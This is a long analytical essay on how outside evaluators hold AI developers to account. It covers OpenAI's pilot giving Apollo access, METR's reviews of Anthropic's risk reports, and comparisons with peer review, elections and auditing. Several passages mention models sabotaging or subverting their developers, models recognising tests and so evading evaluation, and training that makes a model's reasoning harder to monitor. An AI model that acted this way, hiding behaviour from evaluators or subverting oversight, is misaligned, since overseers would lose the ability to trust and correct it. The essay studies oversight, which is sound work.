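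Other critics used to work at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, he objected that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the individual members of their teams. Mowshowitz, who is less hostile than the others, thinks the pilot fails to meet Altman's commitment but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

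OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

OpenAI is right that no regulator or professional body has set rules that everyone accepts, but the company had proposals to work from. The Forum's letter was two months old by then, and it referred to the more detailed AEF-1 standard, which METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio had already begun to use. The lack of settled standards may explain why OpenAI started small, but not why Altman promised employee-like access before the company knew what it could offer.

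Employees may also be reluctant to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, a month before the announcement, and this could make their colleagues cautious whichever side is right about the reason. Those who think OpenAI punished the three for speaking out will find it dangerous to help an assessor, and those who accept that the three mishandled sensitive information may wonder which information counts as sensitive.

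The list of approved employees may help with this, because a person on it has clear permission to talk. It doesn't help an employee who has seen something alarming but isn't on the list. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators against retaliation, but not the staff who talk to them.

### Trade secrets

CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable even if nobody steals a file. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers and engineers. A researcher who has learned that an expensive training method failed at one company can't easily forget it while discussing a similar method at the other.

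Some of OpenAI's restrictions suit this problem better than others. Requiring assessors to use company equipment makes files harder to copy. A short list of interviewees limits how many secrets come up in conversation, but it would do so just as well if Apollo picked the names. The Slack ban keeps assessors from seeing a lot of material unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could instead give them access to only the channels of the teams that train and monitor the models.

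OpenAI and the Forum's signatories also disagree about when to protect a secret. The signatories would let evaluators see intellectual property and let the company redact it from the published report. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may also refuse to show the material at all. This is safer for the company, but Apollo learns less. Even if OpenAI redacts a document from the report, Apollo can use what it read to reach a conclusion and can explain how much the missing evidence matters. But it may not know what a withheld document would have shown.

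Anthropic has given evaluators more access. The six METR employees it admitted in October can see roughly what its own risk staff see, which is close to the Forum's condition. But wide access does not guarantee a full report. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's study of the company had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

According to EconoTimes, Apollo said earlier that the terms of OpenAI's pilot fell short of what a credible embedded evaluation requires. UA.News reports that Apollo also called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Transluce likewise said its own arrangement was not comparable to employee-level access. Both evidently thought limited access was better than none.

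In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that the access was even narrower. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". That part was reinforcement learning.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had meant to give, and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions during talks. According to Infobae, he said assessors were getting access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. Apollo could also ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't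 tell where the limit lies.

The two accounts are compatible, since Meinke may be describing what Apollo had in early December and Chen what it could eventually get. But the difference affects how well Apollo could assess the four claims. With full records of one reinforcement learning run, Apollo could say a good deal about whether that run rewarded subversion, but not about earlier stages of training or other models. To assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, it would need records of what OpenAI's agents did while staff were using them. In a four-month pilot, a month spent negotiating over access could also use up a quarter of the time for research.

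Nightingale's researchers concluded in a memo that the access offered was insufficient to assess the claims, and they expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing but honest, and less harmful than a clean report based on a small part of the evidence. Apollo can publish such a result because OpenAI agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. The agreement also makes it harder for OpenAI to cite the presence of six outside researchers as proof that its models are safe, at least to readers of Apollo's list of the questions it could not assess.

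## What does peer review show about a check that often fails?

Reviewers for scientific journals also judge work mainly on the evidence its authors choose to show them. They miss most errors, often disagree with each other and are kinder to famous authors, yet scientists still rely on them. Peer review is a useful comparison because researchers have run experiments to measure how often it fails, but have done very little work of that kind on the people who assess AI companies.

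### How peer review works

A journal editor usually picks two or three researchers who know the subject. They read the manuscript, write criticisms and recommend that the editor accept it, reject it or ask for changes, but the editor decides. Authors can often suggest reviewers or name people they want the editor to avoid, but the editor doesn't have to agree. At many journals, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors never learn who reviewed it. Other journals hide the names from both sides.

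Large computer science conferences review thousands of papers at once, on a deadline. Software helps match papers with reviewers, senior researchers weigh the reviews, and the programme chairs are responsible for the final list of accepted papers.

Reviewers in both systems don't normally repeat the research, and they seldom check the raw data. A reviewer who reads that 200 patients took a drug generally trusts that there were 200.

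### Planted errors

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested 607 people who review for the BMJ, a British medical journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers to every reviewer one at a time. On the first paper, the average reviewer reported 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers were then trained, either face to face or with a self-taught package. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and the training made little difference.

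These figures may make reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. Someone who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight. The most commonly noticed error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. An editor also hears from several reviewers, who may notice different things. Still, many of the favourable reviews came from people who had missed a serious problem, so such a review isn't good evidence that a paper is sound. A careful reader could also find these errors on the page, whereas invented data can look perfectly consistent.

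### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences on machine learning. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The table shows how many papers received each combination of decisions.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

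The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. This rate understates how inconsistent their acceptances were, because most submissions were going to be rejected anyway. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted.

By reading the papers, the committees avoided only about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would have produced. If they had drawn lots but accepted as many papers as they really did, the first committee would have accepted each paper with a probability of 26.5% and the second with a probability of 25.9%. They would then have disagreed about a paper with a probability of 0.265 × 0.741 + 0.735 × 0.259, or about 39%, which comes to 64 papers.

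Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 882 papers in 2021 and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees disagreed about 23% of papers, compared with about 35% if they had chosen at random. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. Although the conference had grown much larger since 2014, its decisions had not become more arbitrary.

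Disagreement doesn't prove that either committee was wrong, since reviewers can reasonably value different things in a paper. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers that came out elsewhere tended to be cited more if they had scored higher. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if the conclusion is right, it is mildly encouraging for using reviewers as a safety check, where the main job is to catch the bad cases.

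### A famous name

For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. The team varied the name on the manuscript. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

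The editor already knows who Smith is and wants the reviewer's opinion of the paper, even though a busy reader might sensibly treat a good reputation as some evidence of quality. The experiment used one paper in one field with an extreme difference in fame, so the effect is probably smaller for most submissions. Journals can reduce the effect by hiding authors' names, although reviewers sometimes guess them.

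### Why scientists keep it

Defenders of peer review argue that authors take more care when they expect critical experts to read their work. This is plausible but hard to test, because nearly all researchers expect review, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The best support is indirect and comes from psychological experiments in which people had to justify their judgements, which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock surveyed in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more self-critically when they knew in advance that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared how they had reached their conclusions. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to express similar ones.

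More direct evidence suggests that criticism improves papers slightly. For *Manuscript Quality Before and After Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (1994), Steven Goodman and colleagues had assessors grade 111 papers before and after the journal reviewed and edited them. Thirty-three of 34 measures of quality improved. Authors became more open about the limits of their studies and more restrained in their conclusions. Some of the improvement may have come from the journal's editors, since the study didn't separate their work from the reviewers'.

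The last argument is that other scientists can repeat a study after publication and journals can retract it. There is good evidence that this happens, but slowly. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Reviewers had let many weak findings through, and other psychologists exposed them years later. The Lancet took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and did so after an investigation by a journalist, Brian Deer, and a ruling by Britain's medical regulator.

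Much of the case for peer review depends on what happens to a paper after review. This matters for AI because fewer people can check a claim later.

### METR as a referee

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, METR looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, much as a referee does with a manuscript, whereas for its Frontier Risk Report it assessed the danger itself.

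Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR drew on both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, asked Anthropic for assurances about its models, sent follow-up questions and interviewed employees. It agreed with the conclusion. Its questions also improved the work in a small but clear way, by helping Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about how training might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

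In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages that the public version left out, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected more. METR said it was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic sent METR a revised report 20 days after the first version, and METR reviewed both.

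### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered a section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields.

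Most of Anthropic's tests of models' ability to work independently had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the chance was very low. METR also thought the form could nudge people towards lower estimates, because it introduced the survey as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out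 and placed the key question under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments with programmers also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. If a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, any changes of mind will make the result more reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

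METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Even without full automation, this could speed up AI development enough to create the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report that it had done so. A journal editor would normally send a paper back if a reviewer agreed with its conclusion but found the support inadequate.

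Anthropic responded mainly by planning a correction. METR had shared its list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April, and it then wrote two final versions of the review. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would state plainly that one employee had not answered the question. With that correction, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still judged the evidence inadequate because a clearer description would not fix the survey's flaws.

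### The reviews of October and November

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, and METR reviewed two sections of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, covers the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or stopped the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

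METR's review of 5 November again dealt with automated research. METR carried it out alongside its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so this time it could compare both versions of the August report with a large amount of internal data. It again judged the risk low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

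*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a second-hand account on a company's website, gives the details. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but they give readers quite different impressions. METR thought the second would have been more informative.

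A journal referee would rarely catch this sort of thing, because referees and readers usually see much the same text. METR could because Anthropic had shown it both versions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its safety policy. He did not address the complaint that the August report had understated the acceleration.

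### How the two kinds of review compare

The table compares ordinary peer review with METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

| Feature | Journals and conferences | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | An editor or programme chair | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Raw data | Reviewers seldom check it | METR sees some internal data, at Anthropic's discretion |
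| Number of reviewers | Usually two to four, working separately | One outside organisation |
| Power to reject | The editor can refuse to publish | METR can criticise but not block anything |
| Later replication | Possible, though uncommon | Mostly impossible without the company's help |

An author who could choose the only referee would have an advantage. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. METR's May review shows that it will criticise Anthropic in public, but Anthropic could invite a gentler reviewer next time. Someone else could choose the reviewer instead. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board, may request an external review of the risk report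 but had not done so in August. If Anthropic's reputation for caution makes reviewers more generous, as Smith's Nobel Prize seems to have done, blind review can't fix that, because nobody can hide the author's name from METR.

METR has seen much more than a typical referee, including internal reviews and test scores for unreleased models. But it also has to trust the company more than a referee has to trust an author, because it can't tell what else is on the company's servers. When METR announced its first review, it said it had needed to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that METR's practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Without forging anything, such a developer could ask around informally, then send the official survey only to employees it expected to give reassuring answers. METR would receive 16 genuine responses and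 might never learn how the company had picked the respondents.

The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second organisation with the same documents could have reached a different verdict, at least on the less obvious points. Anthropic's staff have also reviewed some of the reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, but neither kind of review counts as a second outside opinion. An AI company could cheaply measure how much reviewers disagree by giving one report to two outside groups that don't confer. It could also use Schroter's method of planting a few errors in a draft to see how many the reviewers find, if the reviewing organisation's managers consent.

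**Power to reject.** By the time METR found the February argument inadequate, Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months, and nothing obliged Anthropic to withdraw the model or redo the survey. Until at least October, Anthropic could even veto METR's reviews, as though an author could stop a referee's report from reaching the editor. During the May review, Anthropic let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information, and in its November review it mentioned only a right to redact.

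A psychologist who doubts a published study can replicate it with new volunteers, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a survey of its employees or rerun its tests on a model it hasn't released. Public use has partly filled this gap. In both March and May, METR became more confident because Opus 4.6 had been available for some time without serious trouble. But this evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to whatever risk the model poses, and outsiders may never get it for a model that a company uses only internally.

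## What do elections show about accountability with poorly informed judges?

METR knew a good deal about Anthropic's survey but couldn't make the company repeat it. Voters, by contrast, can remove an official from office, but most know little about what the official has done. Economists and political scientists have used formal models and field experiments to study how much elections discipline officials under these conditions.

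### Sanctioning and selection

Elections can improve officials' conduct in two ways. Under sanctioning, a mayor who would like to take bribes refuses them for fear of losing the next election. Under selection, voters replace such a mayor with someone who doesn't want bribes.

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973) gives an early model of sanctioning. An official can make extra money from office, for instance when an overpaid government contractor sends business to the official's law firm. Voters see how much the government spends and vote out anyone who exceeds a set limit. The official can take as much as possible now and lose the election, or stay within the limit and collect again next term.

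Suppose an official can take at most 100 per term, the salary is no better than in other jobs, and 100 in the next term is worth 90 today. If voters allow 11, the official complies, giving up 89 now to keep something worth 90. If they allow only 5, the official would have to give up 95, and so takes the full 100 and leaves. Voters therefore have to tolerate a little over 10. A salary 5 above what other jobs pay would lower that to about 5.5, because the office would be worth more to keep.

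Officials in their last term won't face another election, so the threat of being voted out doesn't work on them. Barro mentions two possible remedies: later appointments arranged by a political party, and pensions that depend on good conduct.

A simplified version of this reasoning says that an official refrains from misconduct when

g < δ · Δp · V

Here g is the gain from misconduct, V is the value of another term in office, δ is the weight the official puts on the next term relative to this one, and Δp is how much the misconduct lowers the chance of re-election. If V is 100, δ is 0.9 and Δp is 0.1, the right-hand side is 9, so the threat of losing office deters misconduct only when the gain is below 9. In Barro's model, voters see everything and always vote out officials who misbehave, so Δp is 1 and the limit rises to 90.

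Real voters miss a lot of misconduct and forgive some of what they see. If misconduct has a 25% chance of coming to light, and exposure lowers the chance of re-election by 40 percentage points, then misconduct lowers the overall chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, so Δp is 0.1. An auditor who doubled the detection rate would double the limit from 9 to 18. Voters who punished exposed misconduct twice as heavily would have the same effect.

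### When voters see only results

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models voters who can't observe what officials do. These voters see only their own well-being, which depends on the official's effort multiplied by luck. They re-elect the official if their well-being reaches a cut-off.

The official learns how good their luck is before deciding how hard to work. If the cut-off is 12 and luck is 4, an effort of 3 is enough. If luck is 2, it takes an effort of 6. If luck is only 0.5, re-election would take an effort of 24, which may be more than the office is worth, so the official does nothing and loses. Voters who set the cut-off too high will often see officials give up, and voters who set it too low will get little effort even in good times. Acemoglu's lecture notes on the model, *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2017), describe this as a trade-off between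 how much officials provide and how often they provide it. A 2024 comment on the paper, *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, corrects one of its results, finding that voters do better if they start with a demanding target and relax it over time than if they keep it fixed.

Two of Ferejohn's conclusions about elections are useful for thinking about companies. First, the greater their information advantage over voters, the more officials can keep for themselves. Second, voters with different interests lose most of their control over an official unless they judge the official by a shared measure of how everyone is doing. If each group considers only what it received, the official can satisfy just enough groups to stay in office and neglect the others.

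Ferejohn assumes that all politicians are alike, so voters can't improve results by choosing a better type. Suppose instead that half of them are honest. Honest officials produce good results in 80% of terms, and opportunists in 40%. After one good term, the chance that the official is honest rises from 50% to 67%. After a bad one it falls to 25%, below the 50% chance for an untried challenger. Voters who only want to pick the candidate more likely to be honest will therefore also punish bad results, by voting the incumbent out.

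Using elections to choose good officials can conflict with using them to deter misconduct. If voters are sure that the challenger is worse, they will keep an incumbent who has misbehaved, and an incumbent who knows this has little to fear. Fearon's 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* argued that elections are better understood as a way of choosing good officials than of deterring misconduct, partly because voters themselves doubt they can tell what politicians are doing.

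More recent theory gives some support to this view. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models elections in which good politicians always make an effort and opportunists may shirk. When it is hard to give politicians incentives, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, but selecting good politicians can still bring good results in the long run. This takes many elections, and voters have to endure the bad officials they try along the way.

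### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began drawing lots to decide which towns to audit, and it invited the press and the political parties to watch the draws. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each selected town, checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing residents' complaints. The government then published a summary and sent it to the media.

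In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to study the local elections of October 2004. They looked at 373 first-term mayors who were eligible to run again. The audit came before the vote for 205 of them and after it for the other 168, too late for voters to use. Because chance decided the timing, the economists could compare mayors with similar records whose voters had different information.

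They counted cases of rigged contracts, diverted money and inflated bills. The town of São Francisco do Conde, for example, paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm that won the contract had no construction experience and paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work. It also gave the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

On average, the audits made no clear difference to re-election. But in towns where auditors found two violations, publishing the report before the vote lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, from a base of around 40%. With three violations, the fall was almost 14 points. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished mayors who were more corrupt than they expected.

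Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In towns with one station, mayors with two violations lost 11 points, while those with a clean report gained 17. This fits Snyder and Strömberg's finding that press coverage makes voters better informed. The lottery did not determine which towns had a radio station, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan accounted for other differences between the towns, such as education and political competition.

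The study's evidence on severity is weaker than its fame might suggest. The 7- and 14-point figures come from an analysis that excludes 11 towns with more than five violations, and even then the effect is statistically significant only at the 10% level. With those towns included, mayors lost about 4 points for each extra violation, an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists reasonably treat the 11 towns as outliers, but those towns may be especially relevant to whether very corrupt mayors lose more votes.

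The expected penalty was also much smaller than the penalty for a mayor who was audited, because the lotteries before the election reached only 376 of roughly 5,060 eligible towns, or about 7%. A mayor planning three violations could expect the audits to lower the chance of re-election by only about one percentage point (0.074 × 14). With V at 100 and δ at 0.9, that would deter gains below about 0.9. Mayors also had prosecutors to fear, since prosecutors received the reports, and some mayors may have overestimated the odds of an audit. Still, an effective check may deter very little if it is rarely carried out.

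### Six trials that found nothing

Campaigners often try to inform voters with leaflets, as Brazil did with its audits. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a coordinated set of randomised trials, known as Metaketa I, that tested whether this works. Six trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, in India, ran into practical difficulties. The teams registered their plan for the joint analysis before seeing any data and agreed to publish whatever they found.

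Within two months of an election, researchers in each trial gave individual voters a leaflet, text message or video about a politician's record. News counted as good if it was better than the voter had expected and bad if it was worse. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.62 percentage points. Bad news, which should have lowered support, raised it by 0.36 points. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval for bad news runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 3.5.

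The Brazilian audits that Ferraz and Finan studied also made no clear difference on average, so their results conflict less with these than they seem to. But Dunning and colleagues found no effect even when they separated good news from bad, and no sign that bigger surprises had bigger effects.

They think the most important explanation is that the information did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. Some of the information was mild. In Benin, for instance, voters learned how much their representative took part in parliamentary sessions, which is much less damaging than news of an apartment worth R$600,000.

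The way the news travelled probably mattered too. A voter who receives a text message doesn't know whether anyone else has seen it, while everyone in a small town knows that the mayor has been discussed on the radio. Politicians can also use a public report in their campaigns. In Viçosa, the challenger showed the auditors' findings on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. Three of the Metaketa teams also presented the information in public. This had a large effect when the news was good but not when it was bad, and the effect came mostly from one study, so it is only weak evidence for this explanation.

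Ferraz and Finan may also have overestimated the effect. Their result was borderline and came from a single study, and journals have long preferred to publish positive findings. The six trials are better designed to measure the effect of leaflets, but they can't show what happens when a whole town hears about serious corruption at once.

When an AI monitor publishes a careful report and emails it to subscribers, its work resembles the leaflets more than the Brazilian audits.

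### Sharks and football

Poorly informed voters may also punish officials for events no official could have prevented. In July 1916 sharks killed four people off the coast of New Jersey. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters in the beach counties punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks that November. They estimated, according to Salon (2022), that the attacks reduced his vote share in those counties by more than 3 percentage points. They called this "blind" retrospection, meaning voters judged the president by how they had fared without asking whether he was to blame. Southern Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential elections* quotes them as saying that shark attacks "have no governmental solution".

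Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, compiled data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect of attacks on voting. Achen and Bartels's New Jersey result also became smaller and less certain under other reasonable choices in the analysis. When Fowler and Hall ran the same kind of test in places where no attack had happened, they often found "effects" just as large. Achen and Bartels had reported that a result like theirs would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* gives 32% as a better estimate, based on Fowler and Hall's work.

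Achen and Bartels replied that coastal counties differ from inland ones in many ways, so odd swings there in other years show only that other things influence elections too. That is true, but those other influences also make it harder to be sure that sharks caused the swing in 1916. The shark attacks also damaged the tourist trade, as *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) notes, and voters who lost income may have felt, fairly or not, that the government should have helped. There is a similar dispute over whether college football results affect elections, where the sceptics include Fowler and Montagne, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*.

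Fowler and Hall make the stronger case in the debate over whether voters punished an incumbent for shark attacks, so the episode is poor evidence that voters are foolish. But even sensible voters can punish officials for bad luck. In Ferejohn's model they do so regularly, because they can't separate luck from effort. This weakens discipline, since an official who may lose anyway has less reason to behave well.

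People can misjudge AI companies in the same way. A developer that tests carelessly may go years without a public accident while a careful one has an accident in its first month, and anyone who judges the two by accidents alone will then favour the wrong one. Outside evaluators can help because they can examine a developer's precautions directly.

### Who could vote a company out?

Elections are binding and happen on a known date. METR's findings can discipline a company only if somebody else acts on them.

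The formula can be adapted to AI companies. Suppose Halden, the invented chatbot company, would gain $50 million by releasing a product before finishing its safety tests. An outside report has a 25% chance of revealing this, and customers who read it would cost Halden $100 million in profit the following year. With δ at 0.9, the expected loss is $22.5 million, so Halden releases early. Even if evaluators doubled their detection rate, the expected loss would be $45 million, still less than the gain. If the customer reaction would instead cost Halden $250 million, the expected loss at the 25% detection rate would be about $56 million, and Halden would wait. Better evaluation alone may therefore not change a company's decision.

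**Customers** can leave, and business customers can write safety conditions into their contracts. But they mostly judge a product by what it does for them. A customer whose chatbot writes good software loses nothing when the same chatbot helps a stranger make a weapon. This is Ferejohn's problem of divided voters, except that many of the people at risk are not customers. Customers also need a safer company to switch to, and no company earned more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index.

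Investors have a formal vote in many companies, but it often gives them little power. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. Investors also share in the profits from releasing early. They are more likely to object to a risk that would cost the company money, such as a large lawsuit, than to one that would fall mainly on the public.

Staff know far more than either group, and frontier developers find them hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could determine whether the decision lasted. They used that leverage to keep him when many of them also expected to sell shares in the company. Employees can be excellent judges of a company's conduct, but they have their own interests,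 and their employer can dismiss them.

All these threats also depend on the company caring about its future. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, or that is about to run out of money, is like Barro's official in a last term and has little reason to fear what customers will do later.

Legislators can impose requirements on every AI company at once, including those whose customers and investors are satisfied. Their power over these companies comes closest to the power voters have over politicians, and they have staff who can read a technical report. But they answer to voters who care about many other issues, and AI companies can spend money on their elections.

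### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group prefers a single, light set of national rules to separate state laws. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs, which focused on state elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

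Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress, as its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Advertisements from an allied group attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. Voters who saw them learned little about the law.

A group's win rate doesn't show what such spending achieves, because groups choose their races. One that backs safe candidates will have an impressive record even if its advertisements persuade no one. An attack can also bring its target publicity and donations. Dunning and colleagues cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Money probably matters more in primaries, where the candidates share a party and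 voters often know little about them.

The spending may also influence legislators who never face an attack. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can make the same calculation as Barro's official. If she values another term at 100 and thinks the bill would lower her chance of re-election by 5 percentage points, sponsoring it lowers her expected value by 4.5 after discounting. She may well drop a bill that few of her voters have heard of. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the number of AI bills legislators introduced before and after the super PACs appeared, but public concern about AI was rising over the same months and would have increased that number.

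## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays its fee and can replace it the next year. The same arrangement would give AI companies influence over their auditors.

Suppose Halden, the invented chatbot company, needs a yearly audit and hires the firm that seems easiest to deal with. If that firm writes a harsh report, Halden hires another next time. Other developers also notice which firms are gentle, so those firms win work from stricter ones. Even if nobody took a bribe and every auditor gave its honest opinion, companies would end up with auditors whose opinions suited them.

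An auditor may also soften its findings deliberately. If Halden's account is worth $1 million in future profit, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, criticism costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If getting caught hiding a problem would destroy the auditor's whole business, worth $5 million, but the chance of getting caught is only 2%, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. The auditor does better financially by keeping quiet unless the chance of getting caught rises above 6%.

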